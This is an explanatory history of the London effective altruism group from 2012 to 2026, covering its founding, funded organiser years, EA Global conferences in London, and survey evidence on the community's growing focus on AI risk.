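# The London effective altruism community and its turn towards AI risk, 2012 to 2026

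## How did effective altruism in London begin, and what did its local group do?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others, and acting on them. Its first institutions began in Oxford. According to Giving What We Can, it was launched in 2009 by Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers at the university, and Bernadette Young, a trainee physician and Ord's wife. Its members publicly pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, followed in 2011. Both then became part of an umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to its *About CEA*, the charity's founders came up with the phrase "effective altruism" while setting it up.

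Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that someone might work on, and they often argue about which cause areas deserve the most money and effort. Early answers included global poverty, animal welfare and AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to reduce this risk. The case for working on it often relies on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a lot. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, a wiki entry on the movement's main discussion site, credits Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis with drawing many members to longtermism, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*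 with drawing many to AI safety.

The London group formed in the same years. Its work was community building, which meant bringing people into the movement, introducing them to one another and helping them choose careers and donations. Most of the evidence on how well this worked comes from the people who ran the group.

### Two starting dates

Sam Hilton started the group, but published accounts disagree about when. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)*, last edited in August 2024, gives March 2012. Earlier versions said only "early 2012", but EA Forum editors later changed this to March, citing the group's own About page. In *Effective Altruism London Landscape* (2019), David Nash and lynn (a forum name) also give 2012. Nash later ran the group, but he began volunteering for it only in about 2014.

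Hilton's own older accounts point to 2013. In *How I organise a growing effective altruism group in a big city*, posted on the Forum as weeatquince (2015), he dated his first regular EA socials to the summer of 2013, after helping with irregular Giving What We Can events. *Lessons from a full-time community builder. Part 1 of 4. Impact assessment* (2017), the group's assessment of his first paid year, puts the first social in April 2013.

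The history of the name is another reason 2013 is the better-supported date. *When Did EA Start?* includes a line that its writer wrote in March 2012 while trying to work out what to call the movement. The Effective Altruists Facebook group dates only from November of that year, according to *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. A London group with "effective altruism" in its name in March 2012 would have been among the first anywhere. The 2012 date may well reflect earlier Giving What We Can events, though neither the wiki nor Nash and lynn name any particular event from that year.

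### The volunteer years

To organise the early events, Hilton picked a time and a pub, usually in central London on a weekday evening, and posted the details on Facebook and on Meetup.com, a site where people look for local groups to join. He estimated that this took less than 30 minutes a month, not counting the events themselves, which he would have attended anyway. Events went from one every few months to several a month. Holly Morgan, who had previously run The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, helped found the group. *Meetup : Under the influence @ the Shakespeare's Head* (weeatquince, 2014), a notice for a September 2014 event signed "Sam and Holly", offered newcomers a free drink and reported that the previous month's social had been the biggest yet, with more than 30 people.

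Hilton's examples of themes for these evenings included giving strategically, lab-grown meat, animal activism and how to choose between causes, but not AI. People interested in AI had another group nearby, for readers of LessWrong, a website about rationality whose members took up AI risk early. That group used the same Holborn pub, and in May 2013 *Meetup : London Special Guests* (kerspoon, 2013) invited its members there to meet Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of work on AI risk. The two groups shared some members. In *Diaspora meetup* (2015), a December 2015 thread on the LessWrong mailing list, one of them guessed that there was "a decent amount of overlap" and gave himself as an example.

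By spring 2015 the volunteers wanted more structure, so they held a strategy meeting in April and formed a team for each project. In *EA London Strategy Quarterly*, David Nash (2015) reported the teams' progress up to mid-July. The university team wrote to 13 students, 11 of whom offered some help, and members at four universities were setting up societies, but they missed most of the deadlines for freshers' fairs. The workplace team never met. The same person kept having to organise events, and Nash worried that holding them in a dingy pub on a weeknight put some people off.

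The main attraction was Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing did much to inspire the movement. He gave two talks in June, and Conway Hall's *How to be an Effective Altruist* (2015) lists the first, in aid of the Against Malaria Foundation, as sold out. Over the quarter, the group's Meetup membership rose from 271 to 423, but the number of active members there rose only from 102 to 116.

### Hilton's funded year

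Hilton then proposed a paid organiser for a community made up mostly of working adults, a role that, as far as the group knew, existed in no other city. CEA's outreach team declined to pay for it, though its staff thought it reasonable for others to fund it. A donor, Kit Harris, offered to match other gifts, so the group needed only £12,500 to £15,000 from everyone else, and in June 2016 Hilton left the Treasury for a year. The group registered as a charity on 7 December 2016, according to the Charity Commission's *EFFECTIVE ALTRUISM UK* entry.

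Hilton used a three-stage model. People first become aware of the group through Meetup, word of mouth or the wider movement. Some then engage, mostly by coming to events, and some of those change their behaviour by pledging money, switching careers or starting a project. He tracked awareness by counting contacts on mailing lists and social media, engagement by counting attendance, and behaviour by surveying people and asking for evidence of what they had done.

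Over the year the group spent £19,510, nearly all of it on staff time. It ran about 70 events for 900 different people, of whom 240 came more than once. By its own count, 18 people made a large change (12 took the Giving What We Can pledge and 6 made a change of similar size) and another 174 made smaller changes.

From the number and size of events in earlier years, the group guessed that volunteers alone would have produced a third of the 18 large changes. That leaves 12 to credit to the funding, at a cash cost of £19,510, or about £1,600 each. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Hilton took a low wage, and adding the salary he gave up, all of which the group assumed he would have donated, brings the total to £34,800, or £2,900 per change. If volunteers would have produced half of the changes instead of a third, the cash cost per change rises to about £2,200. All these figures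 leave out volunteers' time and any value from the 174 smaller changes.

The group's own rounded figure was $2,000, compared with roughly $1,000 at other organisations that recruited for the movement. The comparison relied on conversations with people who worked there. One reader commented on the assessment that $2,000 was still worth spending, since a person who gave 10% of their income for about one extra year would repay it. The reader also thought the staff's time was worth more than the money. Hilton replied that he had few better uses for his time.

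Hilton published forecasts before the year began, so readers can check them. The results here already exclude what volunteers would have achieved.

| Measure | Forecast | Credited to the funding |
|---|---|---|
| New contacts | 1,500–2,500 | 2,250 |
| Different people attending | 400–800 | 600 |
| People attending more than once | 50–250 | 160 |
| Large changes of behaviour | 30–85 | 12 |
| Pledges (part of the row above) | 20–55 | 8 |

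The attendance forecasts were good. The pledge forecast was at least two and a half times the actual number, and *Lessons from a full-time community builder* attributes this mainly to self-reports. People had rated the group's effect on their behaviour eight out of eight, but could not point to clear changes when asked. The count was also strict, leaving out anyone who only planned to change career or give more.

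The self-reports explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Hilton and others had made two estimates in early 2016. One drew on the group's own experience, including survey answers from 21 regulars, and came out at 80 to 135 significant changes. The other assumed that London could win pledges and career changes about as cheaply as Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours did, and came out at 20 to 40 pledges. They published the second range but raised its top to 55 because of the first. The lower bound of 20, which London also missed, therefore came from the comparison with larger organisations. A local group running pub evenings may have been a more expensive way to find pledgers than those organisations were.

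While he was the group's paid organiser, Hilton told the student magazine *Artefact*, in *How effective are effective altruists?*, that hundreds of people had been to career workshops that year and that roughly half had changed their career path as a result. The group's assessment reports that workshops for more than 250 students produced a little over 20 "impact-adjusted" plan changes. That measure is weighted, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Hilton's impression was far higher than the group's count. The interviewer was sceptical, finding the movement too white and doubting that its London chapter was doing much original work. Hilton himself donated to community building and to global poverty, above all to the Against Malaria Foundation and a deworming charity.

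Pub socials took the least organising, and the attendance data show that newcomers who started at one were more likely to return than those who started at a talk. Of 263 people whose first event was a social, 48 (18%) came to another event within 50 days, compared with 15 of 221 (7%) for talks. Only a small mixed category of other events had a higher rate, at 11 of 23. The attendance data don't capture some of the results the group was proudest of. Two regulars founded student societies at the London School of Economics and University College London. Hilton's group helped start the High Impact Policy Engine, a network for civil servants. One attendee used contacts from EA London events to help set up a parliamentary group on future generations. The group picked out these success stories itself, but they had a large influence on what it tried next.

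### From attendance to introductions

In October 2017 Morgan, Hilton and Nash asked donors for £32,945 to employ two people part-time through 2018. Hilton was returning to the civil service and stayed on as a trustee. Nash, who wanted to move out of data analysis, would work three days a week as community director, and Morgan would likely work four days as strategy director. They planned to spend less effort on finding new people and more on helping those already committed into better careers and supporting the groups and projects they started. They argued that the movement was mainly short of talented people working on the most important problems, and that a local group could bring such people together in person, which a website could not.

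Nash's target for these committed members was repeat attendance at events, and the forecast for the year was 390. The three also expected ten new groups or projects and 13 pledges, far fewer than in 2016. Donors gave the full amount.

The group soon stopped targeting repeat attendance. In 2019 CEA began paying Nash to work full time, while Morgan took time out to study, and Nash's strategy for that year did not target attendance at all. Some of the 2017 socials had drawn more than 70 people, many of them newcomers with little interest in altruism, effectiveness or both, which made it harder for members who did care to meet anyone useful. Nash also thought that a group that chased attendance might miss the people who could do the most good or give the most help, because they were likely to be busy with their jobs (David Nash, *EA London Community Building Lessons Learnt*, 2019).

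He called the new focus coordination. He wrote a monthly newsletter of jobs, research and events, met people one-to-one to talk about their careers, kept a directory of members willing to be contacted, and supported small groups for particular professions and causes. The group kept its monthly social but mostly stopped running large public events, pledge drives, retreats, stalls and training workshops. Paid city organisers were no longer new by then. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) lists grants for the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers across 20 groups.

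For the same reason, the group left Meetup.com, which Hilton had highly recommended in 2015. Nash found that it often gave people a worse first impression of effective altruism. He told the organiser of another group that people mainly joined Meetup to find hobbies or friends, so it raised attendance but was "the wrong digital tool" for what most groups wanted. On Facebook he could ask people questions as they joined and message them afterwards.

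This was a reasonable choice for a group that wanted better conversations, but it had drawbacks. Open socials had brought back more newcomers than any other kind of event, and by leaving Meetup the group lost one way of reaching them. The new strategy's results are also harder for an outsider to judge than a count of pledges, because the value of an introduction may take years to show and depends on what the two people would have done without it. Nash intended to rely largely on case studies to assess it.

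The group's most detailed membership figures are in the *Landscape* post. It is dated May 2019, but Nash and lynn must have kept revising it, because it refers to habits "pre pandemic" and lists Conjecture, an AI company founded in 2022. A citation in the EA Forum wiki describes it as "updated 2021". The figures are best read as dating from between 2019 and 2022, and not necessarily all from the same time. According to the post, the mailing list had 2,200 subscribers, about half of whom opened each newsletter. The Facebook group had 2,900 members, more than 530 people were on the messaging service Slack, and more than 150 were in the directory. Perhaps 100 to 200 people went to an event about once a month.

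In the *Artefact* interview, Hilton had estimated that the mailing list had about 3,000 people, the Facebook group had about 1,300, and probably fewer than 150 had come to two events in six months. Facebook membership more than doubled between the two counts. The number of regulars seems to have grown much less, although both figures are guesses and monthly attendance is a stricter test than two events in six months. Nash and lynn also guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that the group was in touch with fewer than 10% of the Londoners who had heard of effective altruism and about half of those who were highly engaged in it. The other half of the highly engaged kept up through their jobs, their reading or friends from university.

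## How did Oxford's institutions and the EA Global conferences shape London?

When Sam Hilton was organising the first London socials in pubs, Oxford already had effective altruist charities with paid staff and a university institute that studied human extinction. Hilton's group had nothing comparable. It later got money and contacts from Oxford, and from 2017 London hosted EA Global, the conference that Oxford's main effective altruist charity organised.

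### What Oxford had

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) mattered most to London because it ran the conferences and paid local organisers. CEA (2026) reported 66 core staff for 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, and operating costs of $21.8 million. It was still legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that had once housed several of the movement's organisations. CEA was the last one left and hoped to become independent by mid-2026.

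Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study the biggest risks and opportunities facing humanity, and it became an early centre of work on AI risk. In autumn 2017 it launched a programme on the governance of AI, which later became a separate organisation, GovAI. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring and raising money. FHI closed in April 2024.

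The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also part of the university, brought philosophers and economists together to work on how to compare causes and how much weight to give future generations. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

From 2021 many of these people worked in Trajan House, an office and event space that Effective Ventures opened in central Oxford. Its tenants included FHI, GPI, GovAI and the statistics website Our World in Data, all of which have since left. CEA took over the building in August 2025, and its main users are now CEA and Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. The people who work there meet over a daily lunch.

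In an update on the building, the Centre for Effective Altruism credits Oxford research with longtermism, the concept of existential risk and the field of AI governance. CEA was advertising desks at the time, and the claim slightly overstates Oxford's role. Nick Beckstead, for example, wrote his thesis on longtermism at Rutgers University in New Jersey. But Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord all worked in Oxford, and no group of researchers in London had a similar influence on the movement's ideas in its early years.

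### Money and people

The London group was already planning its turn from large public events to introductions in October 2017, before CEA's grant began paying for David Nash's full-time post in 2019. This suggests that the new funder had not asked for the change. In November 2017, CEA wrote that it planned to encourage more one-to-one and small-group meetings, both at its own events and in its support for local groups. The two organisations seem to have reached similar views at about the same time, although having a funder that agreed with him probably made Nash's strategy easier to sustain.

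There is less evidence about people who lived in one city and worked for an organisation in the other. Trajan House, in Oxford, has space for individuals from 80,000 Hours and from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Both organisations are based in London, and CEA lists good transport links to London among the building's attractions. One attendee of the 2025 London conference wrote to MacAskill beforehand and credits their meeting with a job at Forethought, which is based in Oxford.

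Some of GPI's subject matter has reached London too. PhilEvents lists the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* at the London School of Economics in December 2026, with Greaves among the speakers. The workshop's topics include transformative AI and how to weigh the effects of our actions on different kinds of minds.

### How the conference came to London

EA Global is the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) series of application-only conferences for people already committed to effective altruism. Oxford hosted it before London did. According to *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), CEA's collection of staff memories, the first three conferences took place in California, Oxford and Melbourne within one month in 2015. Oxford also hosted an EAGx in 2016. Local volunteers organise these regional conferences with CEA's support, and they are open to people with less experience.

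CEA planned three EA Global conferences for 2017. *Save the Date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco* (Labenz, 2017) gave the third location only as "Oxford / London, UK", in October or November. The San Francisco event would be the largest and would focus on the community. The British event would be smaller and would cover the movement's core principles, including prioritisation, ethics and philosophy.

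CEA chose London, and held the conference on 3–5 November in the Sherfield Building of Imperial College. By then it had changed its description of the event, and its *EA Global* page advertised an advanced conference on research and intellectual exploration, with a poster session and career coaching from 80,000 Hours. More than 500 people came, despite the plan for a small event. CEA later put total attendance at all three 2017 conferences at about 1,200, so London accounted for over two-fifths.

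The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) used the London conference to test whether more advanced content would get people more deeply involved. *CEA update, November 2017* (2017) reported the results afterwards. (The update is dated 1 November, two days before the conference opened, so CEA must have finished it later.) Of the 253 people who had answered the survey so far, 68% had wanted to deepen their understanding of effective altruist ideas, and 83% of those said they had fully met or exceeded that goal. Five staff members also held 15-minute meetings with about a third of the attendees, which CEA thought very valuable. But CEA also recognised that admitting only people who knew the ideas well would deprive newcomers of the chance to meet them.

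It kept the restriction anyway. *Save the dates for EA Global* (2018), the next year's announcement, suggested that newcomers would be better off at an EAGx. In *Event Review*, Harris (2018) gave the October 2018 London conference five stars for professionals in animal advocacy and four for beginners. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Applications for EA Global* (2019) again asked for a solid understanding of effective altruism. Tickets cost £299 until the end of July and £399 after that, with discounts for those who needed them.

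This made EA Global an odd fit with the local group, whose socials were open to anyone. CEA doesn't currently give priority to local applicants, and the group has no part in admissions. London EA Events' *EA Global* entry in EA UK's calendar listed the 2026 conference only for visibility and sent readers to CEA to apply. London hosted a large gathering of the movement every year, but someone who enjoyed the group's pub evenings might well not get in.

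Oxford, meanwhile, kept the regional format. CEA's calendar, *Upcoming conferences*, gives 25–27 September 2026 for the latest EAGxOxford.

### Growth, and what it cost

The figures below include people from many countries, so they are a poor measure of the size of London's own community. A blank cell means the figure is missing.

| Year | Dates | Venue | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3–5 November | Imperial College London | over 500 |
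| 2018 | 26–28 October | | |
| 2019 | 18–20 October | The Brewery | |
| 2020 | No London conference | | |
| 2021 | 29–31 October | | about 900 in person, 630 online |
| 2022 | 15–17 April | | about 1,300–1,500 |
| 2023 | 19–21 May | Tobacco Dock | |
| 2024 | | | about 1,425 |
| 2025 | 6–8 June | InterContinental London – The O2 | 1,596 |
| 2026 | 29–31 May | InterContinental London – The O2 | |

CEA held its 2020 events online because of the pandemic. When the conference returned to London in October 2021, the organisers doubled its in-person size at short notice. CEA's main measure of success was the number of new connections, meaning people whom an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. People who came in person reported 10.2 on average, and those online 2.4. The total was about 10,700, compared with roughly 8,900 at all of CEA's 2019 conferences. CEA judged that the London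 weekend was probably more valuable than its whole 2019 programme.

One regular attendee doubted this. He argued that admitting more junior people produces many more connections, but that a lot of them are between people who can't do much for each other, and that senior people may have to sit through more meetings before they find a useful one. He had also found the average participant less promising than in earlier years. CEA's events team largely accepted his point about measurement and said it planned to check later whether connections had led to anything.

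The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* gives the next year's range, which applies to each of that year's three conferences and not to London specifically. Money became tighter after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. For 2023 CEA cut some meals and most travel grants, and expected attendance to fall to perhaps 1,000 per conference. Happier Lives Institute's *EA Global* listing places that year's London event at Tobacco Dock in Wapping, but doesn't show whether the attendance forecast was right.

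*A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025), by the CEA employee who ran the 2025 conference, is the best account of a single year. It reports 1,596 attendees, 12% more than in 2024, which implies about 1,425 that year. The 2025 conference was the largest EA Global so far, and Harling thought it was probably the largest in-person gathering of effective altruists ever. It was only modestly bigger than the 2022 conferences, though, and most of the growth since 2017 had come by 2022.

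The cost per person had fallen much faster. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* put the net cost per attendee at about $1,900 in 2023 and $1,300 in 2024, without adjusting for inflation. For London in 2025 it was around $850. Multiplying by attendance gives a net cost of nearly $1.4 million for one weekend, roughly fifty times what Hilton's group spent in its first funded year.

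Harling also said that attendees' satisfaction in 2025 was the highest ever for an EA Global. CEA asks attendees how likely they would be, from 0 to 10, to recommend the conference to a friend or colleague with similar interests, and the 2025 average was 9.07. CEA's report on the year made the safer claim that this was the highest in four years. In-person attendees gave London 9.1 in 2021, rounded to one decimal place, so the 2025 score is clearly a record only if the 2021 score includes online attendees, who were less satisfied. About a third of attendees (523 people) answered in 2025, compared with 74% of in-person attendees in 2021. If happier people were more likely to reply, the lower response rate would have inflated the 2025 score more than the 2021 score.

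Shortly before applications closed for the 2026 conference, *David Solar's quick takes* reported that CEA already had more applications than the year before and that the conference looked set to be the biggest yet. Solar was one of the organisers and was urging people to apply, and applications are a poor substitute for a final count, so the table leaves the 2026 cell empty.

### AI on the programme

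The share of sessions in 2017 and 2026 whose title or description was mainly about AI would be a good measure of AI's prominence at these conferences. Calculating it requires the complete agenda for each year, which CEA gives attendees through an event app. The topics CEA advertised and the sessions people later described are weaker evidence.

CEA listed four topics in advance for 2017, none of them about AI: research on basic income, moral trade, effective altruism in government and policy, and individual versus collective action. Moral trade is an arrangement in which people with different values each do something the other cares about. Afterwards, CEA highlighted sessions on policy reform and health, and workshops on decision-making, productivity and self-care.

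But AI's absence from that list is weak evidence about the movement's interest in it, because Labenz had given each of the year's conferences its own theme and had put machine learning and technological unemployment among the possible topics for Boston. *Effective Altruism Global London* (2017), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that two CSER staff members led a workshop and gave a talk at the conference, and encouraged dozens of students and early-career researchers to work on existential risk. CSER studies AI among other risks, but the notice doesn't give the subject of either session.

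The programme has also always depended on what CEA wanted to promote. In 2022 Angelina Li, the staff member in charge of content, wanted more on animal welfare and organised a panel on fish and shrimp. One speaker, Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla of the Shrimp Welfare Project, worried that nobody would mention shrimp if he didn't. His organisation was later featured on the 80,000 Hours podcast and began to get much more attention. A complete count of sessions would therefore partly measure which causes the organisers thought needed promoting.

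AI was much more prominent by 2025. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, gave the closing session on effective altruism's relationship to AI safety and on the movement's broader importance. More than 400 people, about a quarter of those at the conference, filled the room. FHI had closed the year before, but researchers from Oxford were still advising a London audience on how the movement should think about AI.

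Harling's account gives the subject of only two other sessions: a panel on insect farming and a presentation of early results from the Digital Consciousness Model, an attempt to assess whether AI systems might be conscious. Under the counting rule above, two of the three sessions count as AI sessions, but Harling chose them as highlights from dozens, so the fraction doesn't show how much of the whole agenda was about AI. The talk on consciousness is also more about the welfare of AI systems than about the danger they might pose to people.

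CEA kept EA Global a general effective altruism conference rather than turning it into an AI conference. In 2024 it had recommitted to a "principles-first" approach, promoting effective altruism's general principles instead of organising around one cause. Harling said the 2025 programme was meant to reflect both the movement's roots and the ways it was changing, and the speakers included Ord and the development economist Rachel Glennerster. By then CEA's events team also had an AI Events Program Lead. If some AI gatherings now take place separately, more of CEA's events work could concern AI than EA Global's agenda suggests.

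Most of what people do at the conference is meet each other outside the scheduled programme. Harling estimated that more than 10,000 meetings had probably taken place over the 2025 weekend, compared with dozens of talks and workshops. The accounts from 2026 are mostly about such meetings. MIT FutureTech (2026), an American research group, reported that its eight representatives met staff from the British government's AI safety institute, the World Bank, Longview and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. The group also reported a lot of excitement about its work among people in AI economics and in AI safety and governance. ML4Good (2026), which runs eight-day training courses for careers in AI safety, held a meetup for former students.

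These accounts come from AI organisations describing their own weekends, so they naturally focus on AI. Another attendee, a blogger with a strong interest in animal welfare, wrote mainly about meeting philosophers and people who had left prestigious careers to develop cultivated meat. But he also met a leading figure in farmed animal welfare who thought there was a real chance that factory farming would continue after artificial general intelligence arrived.

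## When did AI risk become a leading concern in London, and why?

AI took up little of the London group's time in 2016 and 2017. Sam Hilton, posting as weeatquince (2016), asked donors in *Effective Altruism London* to pay for his first year and forecast more than £120,000 in extra donations to top charities. His examples of London organisations linked to the movement were the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms; the Against Malaria Foundation; and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to charity.

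Hilton spent about 16% of his funded year on subgroups. *Lessons from a full-time community builder* lists seven new ones, none of them about AI: student societies at the London School of Economics and University College London, two policy groups, and groups for finance, animal welfare and Quakers. The assessment also names past regulars who had gone on to larger projects, including one who worked on happiness and mental health and one who founded a charity evaluator.

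This probably understates how many Londoners were interested in AI. LessWrong readers already had their own group, so people who wanted to meet and talk about AI didn't need Hilton to start another.

The October 2017 plan from EA London (2017) listed about a dozen existing groups and projects that it might support over the following year, including ones on climate change and education, but again none on AI. EA London also promised to help develop "the new Far Future group". "Far future" was then a common label for longtermist concerns, so the group presumably discussed AI, although the plan doesn't describe its subject. In the strategy from EA London (2019), the groups to support included ones on finance, animals and software, but none on AI or the far future. David Nash's group was still neutral between causes, and he thought that pressing people to switch causes could make them resist.

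### The 2017 retreat

In late summer 2017, 33 people went on a retreat with the London group. Nine of them changed their minds about which cause was most important and five changed their career plans, according to *Lessons from a full-time community builder*. The assessment doesn't record which causes the nine moved from or to. Self-reports had also proved unreliable during Hilton's funded year.

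*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes what was almost certainly the same retreat. Tobes recalls walking through the Mendip Hills in Somerset with about 20 others and talking to a cheerful stranger who worked at Google DeepMind, the London AI company. Tobes asked whether people would build AI that could do anything a human can. The researcher replied, "Yes, and soon," but Tobes didn't really believe him.

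Tobes's view changed over several years. After many more such conversations, Tobes listened to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* while cycling around Richmond Park in the summer of 2018, and thought it sounded like science fiction. A few weeks later Tobes found the argument frightening, but a friend at a London policy event said experts expected powerful AI to take at least 40 more years. In 2021 a machine learning student at a London university told Tobes he felt lonely because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. By February 2023, as OpenAI released one striking system after another, Tobes was waking most mornings with a vague sense of doom.

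In June 2023 Tobes organised an evening on AI governance in East London, with eight speakers and about 70 guests. Guests put notes on a wall chart to show when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest cluster of notes was at around a 25% chance of catastrophe, with AGI arriving in about 20 years. The second largest was at around 75%, with AGI arriving in about seven. The guests had chosen to spend an evening on AI, so the chart doesn't show what London's effective altruists thought in general.

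Tobes warns that the stories come from a "so so" memory, and hindsight may make the early warnings seem clearer than they were. The account is still useful because it shows several influences on one person: the local group arranged the meeting, a London employer had brought the researcher to the city, the book came from Oxford, and progress in AI made the argument feel urgent.

### What the surveys show

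The EA Survey, which researchers at Rethink Charity and later Rethink Priorities have run in most years since 2014, covers the whole movement. When Rethink Charity asked in 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they now prioritised a different cause from when they joined. Of those, 57% had left global poverty, and 54% had moved to the long-term future, a category that includes AI and other threats to humanity's survival.

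The first percentage is more reliable than the second. People wrote down the cause they had left, but the question didn't ask for their new one, so the researchers inferred it from another question that made everyone choose a single broad cause. Among people who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, AI was the most common top priority, though well short of a majority chose it. The survey also reached only people who were still involved, so it misses those who left because they disliked the new direction.

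By 2024 AI had drawn level with global health. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that, of the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes, around 70% rated each as a top or near-top priority. AI was the top priority for 35% and global health for 30%. Since 2022, ratings had risen only for AI and animal welfare.

None of these surveys reports how many Londoners put AI first, but some national comparisons are available. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, 14.0% of British respondents made AI their top priority, compared with 19.3% of respondents worldwide and 20.3% of Americans. British respondents were unusually committed to giving. Nearly half had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, and the largest group in London, about a third, were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more.

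By 2022 British respondents had overtaken Americans in how far they leaned towards longtermist causes, and Elsey and Moss found the same order in the geography report of the *EA Survey 2024*. The 2024 gap was small, at about 0.18 points, when individual scores typically varied by about one point. The 2018 result counts people who put AI first, while the later ones compare average ratings of several causes, so the results can't be used to calculate how far British opinion moved. The change of order still suggests that support for prioritising AI grew faster in Britain than in America between 2018 and 2022.

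Oxford may account for some of that. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that people in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI significantly higher than people in Chicago. It reported no such difference for London.

Survey responses provide one indirect reason to think London now leans towards AI. In 2024, 49% of London respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement with the movement, compared with 24% of Americans and 28% of continental Europeans. Highly engaged people favour AI and related causes much more than others do. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, 47% of them gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a cause such as global health, while less engaged people slightly favoured causes such as global health. But London supplied 6.7% of the 2024 sample, probably a little over 100 people, and highly engaged Londoners might differ from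 those elsewhere.

### Four explanations

*Ideas from Oxford* came early enough to have influenced London. Beckstead's thesis and Bostrom's book both appeared before Hilton's funded year, and EA London thanked Beckstead and MacAskill for advice on its 2018 plan. But anyone in the world could read the same work, and if being near Oxford had been enough, Britain should have been ahead on AI in 2018 rather than behind. The argument came from Oxford, but something else must explain why it took hold in London when it did.

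*Employers* are the most specifically local explanation, and the dates are a problem for it too.

| Organisation | What it is | In London since |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI company, bought by Google in 2014 | 2010 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research group on how advanced AI could cause extreme suffering | 2019 |
| Conjecture | AI safety company | 2022 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | American AI companies with London offices | 2023 |
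| London Initiative for Safe AI | Shared office for AI safety | 2023 |
| AI Security Institute | Government body that tests AI models, at first named the AI Safety Institute | 2023 |

DeepMind was in London before the effective altruism group, but for years its presence made little visible difference to the group's programme. Most of the other employers arrived after British opinion had shifted, so they can't have started the change.

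Some of the influence may have come from organisations that had turned to AI before they moved to London. The Center on Long-Term Risk ran projects on global health and farm animals from Switzerland and Germany before it narrowed its focus to AI. It then moved from Berlin to London, partly to attract and keep staff and partly to work with researchers already in London and Oxford.

The growth in jobs better explains why so many people who work on AI safety now live in London. In 2017, a graduate worried about AI had few places in the city to work on it. By the end of 2023, companies, research groups and the government all offered such jobs, and people moved to London to take them.

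*Funding* is harder to test as an explanation. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the movement's largest funder, made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016, which fits the rise in the surveys reasonably well. But the London group relied on donations from individuals until 2019, and its plans do not suggest that donors wanted more work on AI. The period after 2022 provides better evidence. The collapse of FTX left the movement with less money, and Pedersen and Moss suggest that the changing supply of funds may have affected how people rated causes in general, but ratings for AI still rose. Grants probably did more to create jobs and offices than to change what people believed.

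The *movement's general shift* towards AI is the explanation that best fits the dates. AI's average rating has risen steadily since 2015, when a survey first asked about causes, and the change took place in many countries. London's effective altruists read the same websites and took the same career advice as those elsewhere. 80,000 Hours was one likely channel. EA London's 2018 plan listed work on one of 80,000 Hours' top causes as an example of a high-impact career. In the 2019 survey, people who had discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher rating, after Rethink Charity adjusted for other characteristics. This is only an association, and the statistical models explained at most 11% of the variation in people's ratings.

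In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI, much too late to have caused the London community's turn towards AI risk. The decision matters more for the community's future, because newcomers who look to the movement for general career advice now find an organisation focused mainly on one problem.

The wider movement's shift towards AI only partly explains London's, because that shift also needs explaining. From late 2022, one simple reason is that AI systems became much better and everyone could see it. Tobes's mornings of dread date from those months. But progress in AI can't explain why support for animal welfare rose over the same period, or why AI had been gaining support since 2015. Most likely, Oxford's arguments spread through the whole movement, progress in AI later made them more persuasive, and the new employers then brought the people who had been persuaded together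 in London.

### Does AI dominate?

The surveys don't support the claim that AI dominates, if that means most members put it first. About two-thirds of respondents in 2024 did not make AI a top priority. On average, respondents said the movement should give about 35% of its resources to longtermist causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to helping animals.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that people active in the movement thought AI less promising than global health or animal welfare. A member of the EA Survey team replied that this was overstated. The team's much larger samples put AI almost level with global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare, and the overall average hid strong support for longtermist causes among the most engaged. Highly engaged people are the most likely to run events and take jobs in the movement, so a visitor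 in London could hear about AI all evening even though most people in the community would put another cause first.

The list of London organisations is also mixed. Nash and lynn (2022) recall in *EA Landscape in the UK* (last updated in August 2024) that in 2015 London had only Founders Pledge and some charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Their later list has eight organisations under global development alone, including the Malaria Consortium and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project. Ambitious Impact, which trains people to start charities, has an office near Liverpool Street. Each new group of trainees adds more organisations there or nearby, mostly in global health, health security and animal welfare.

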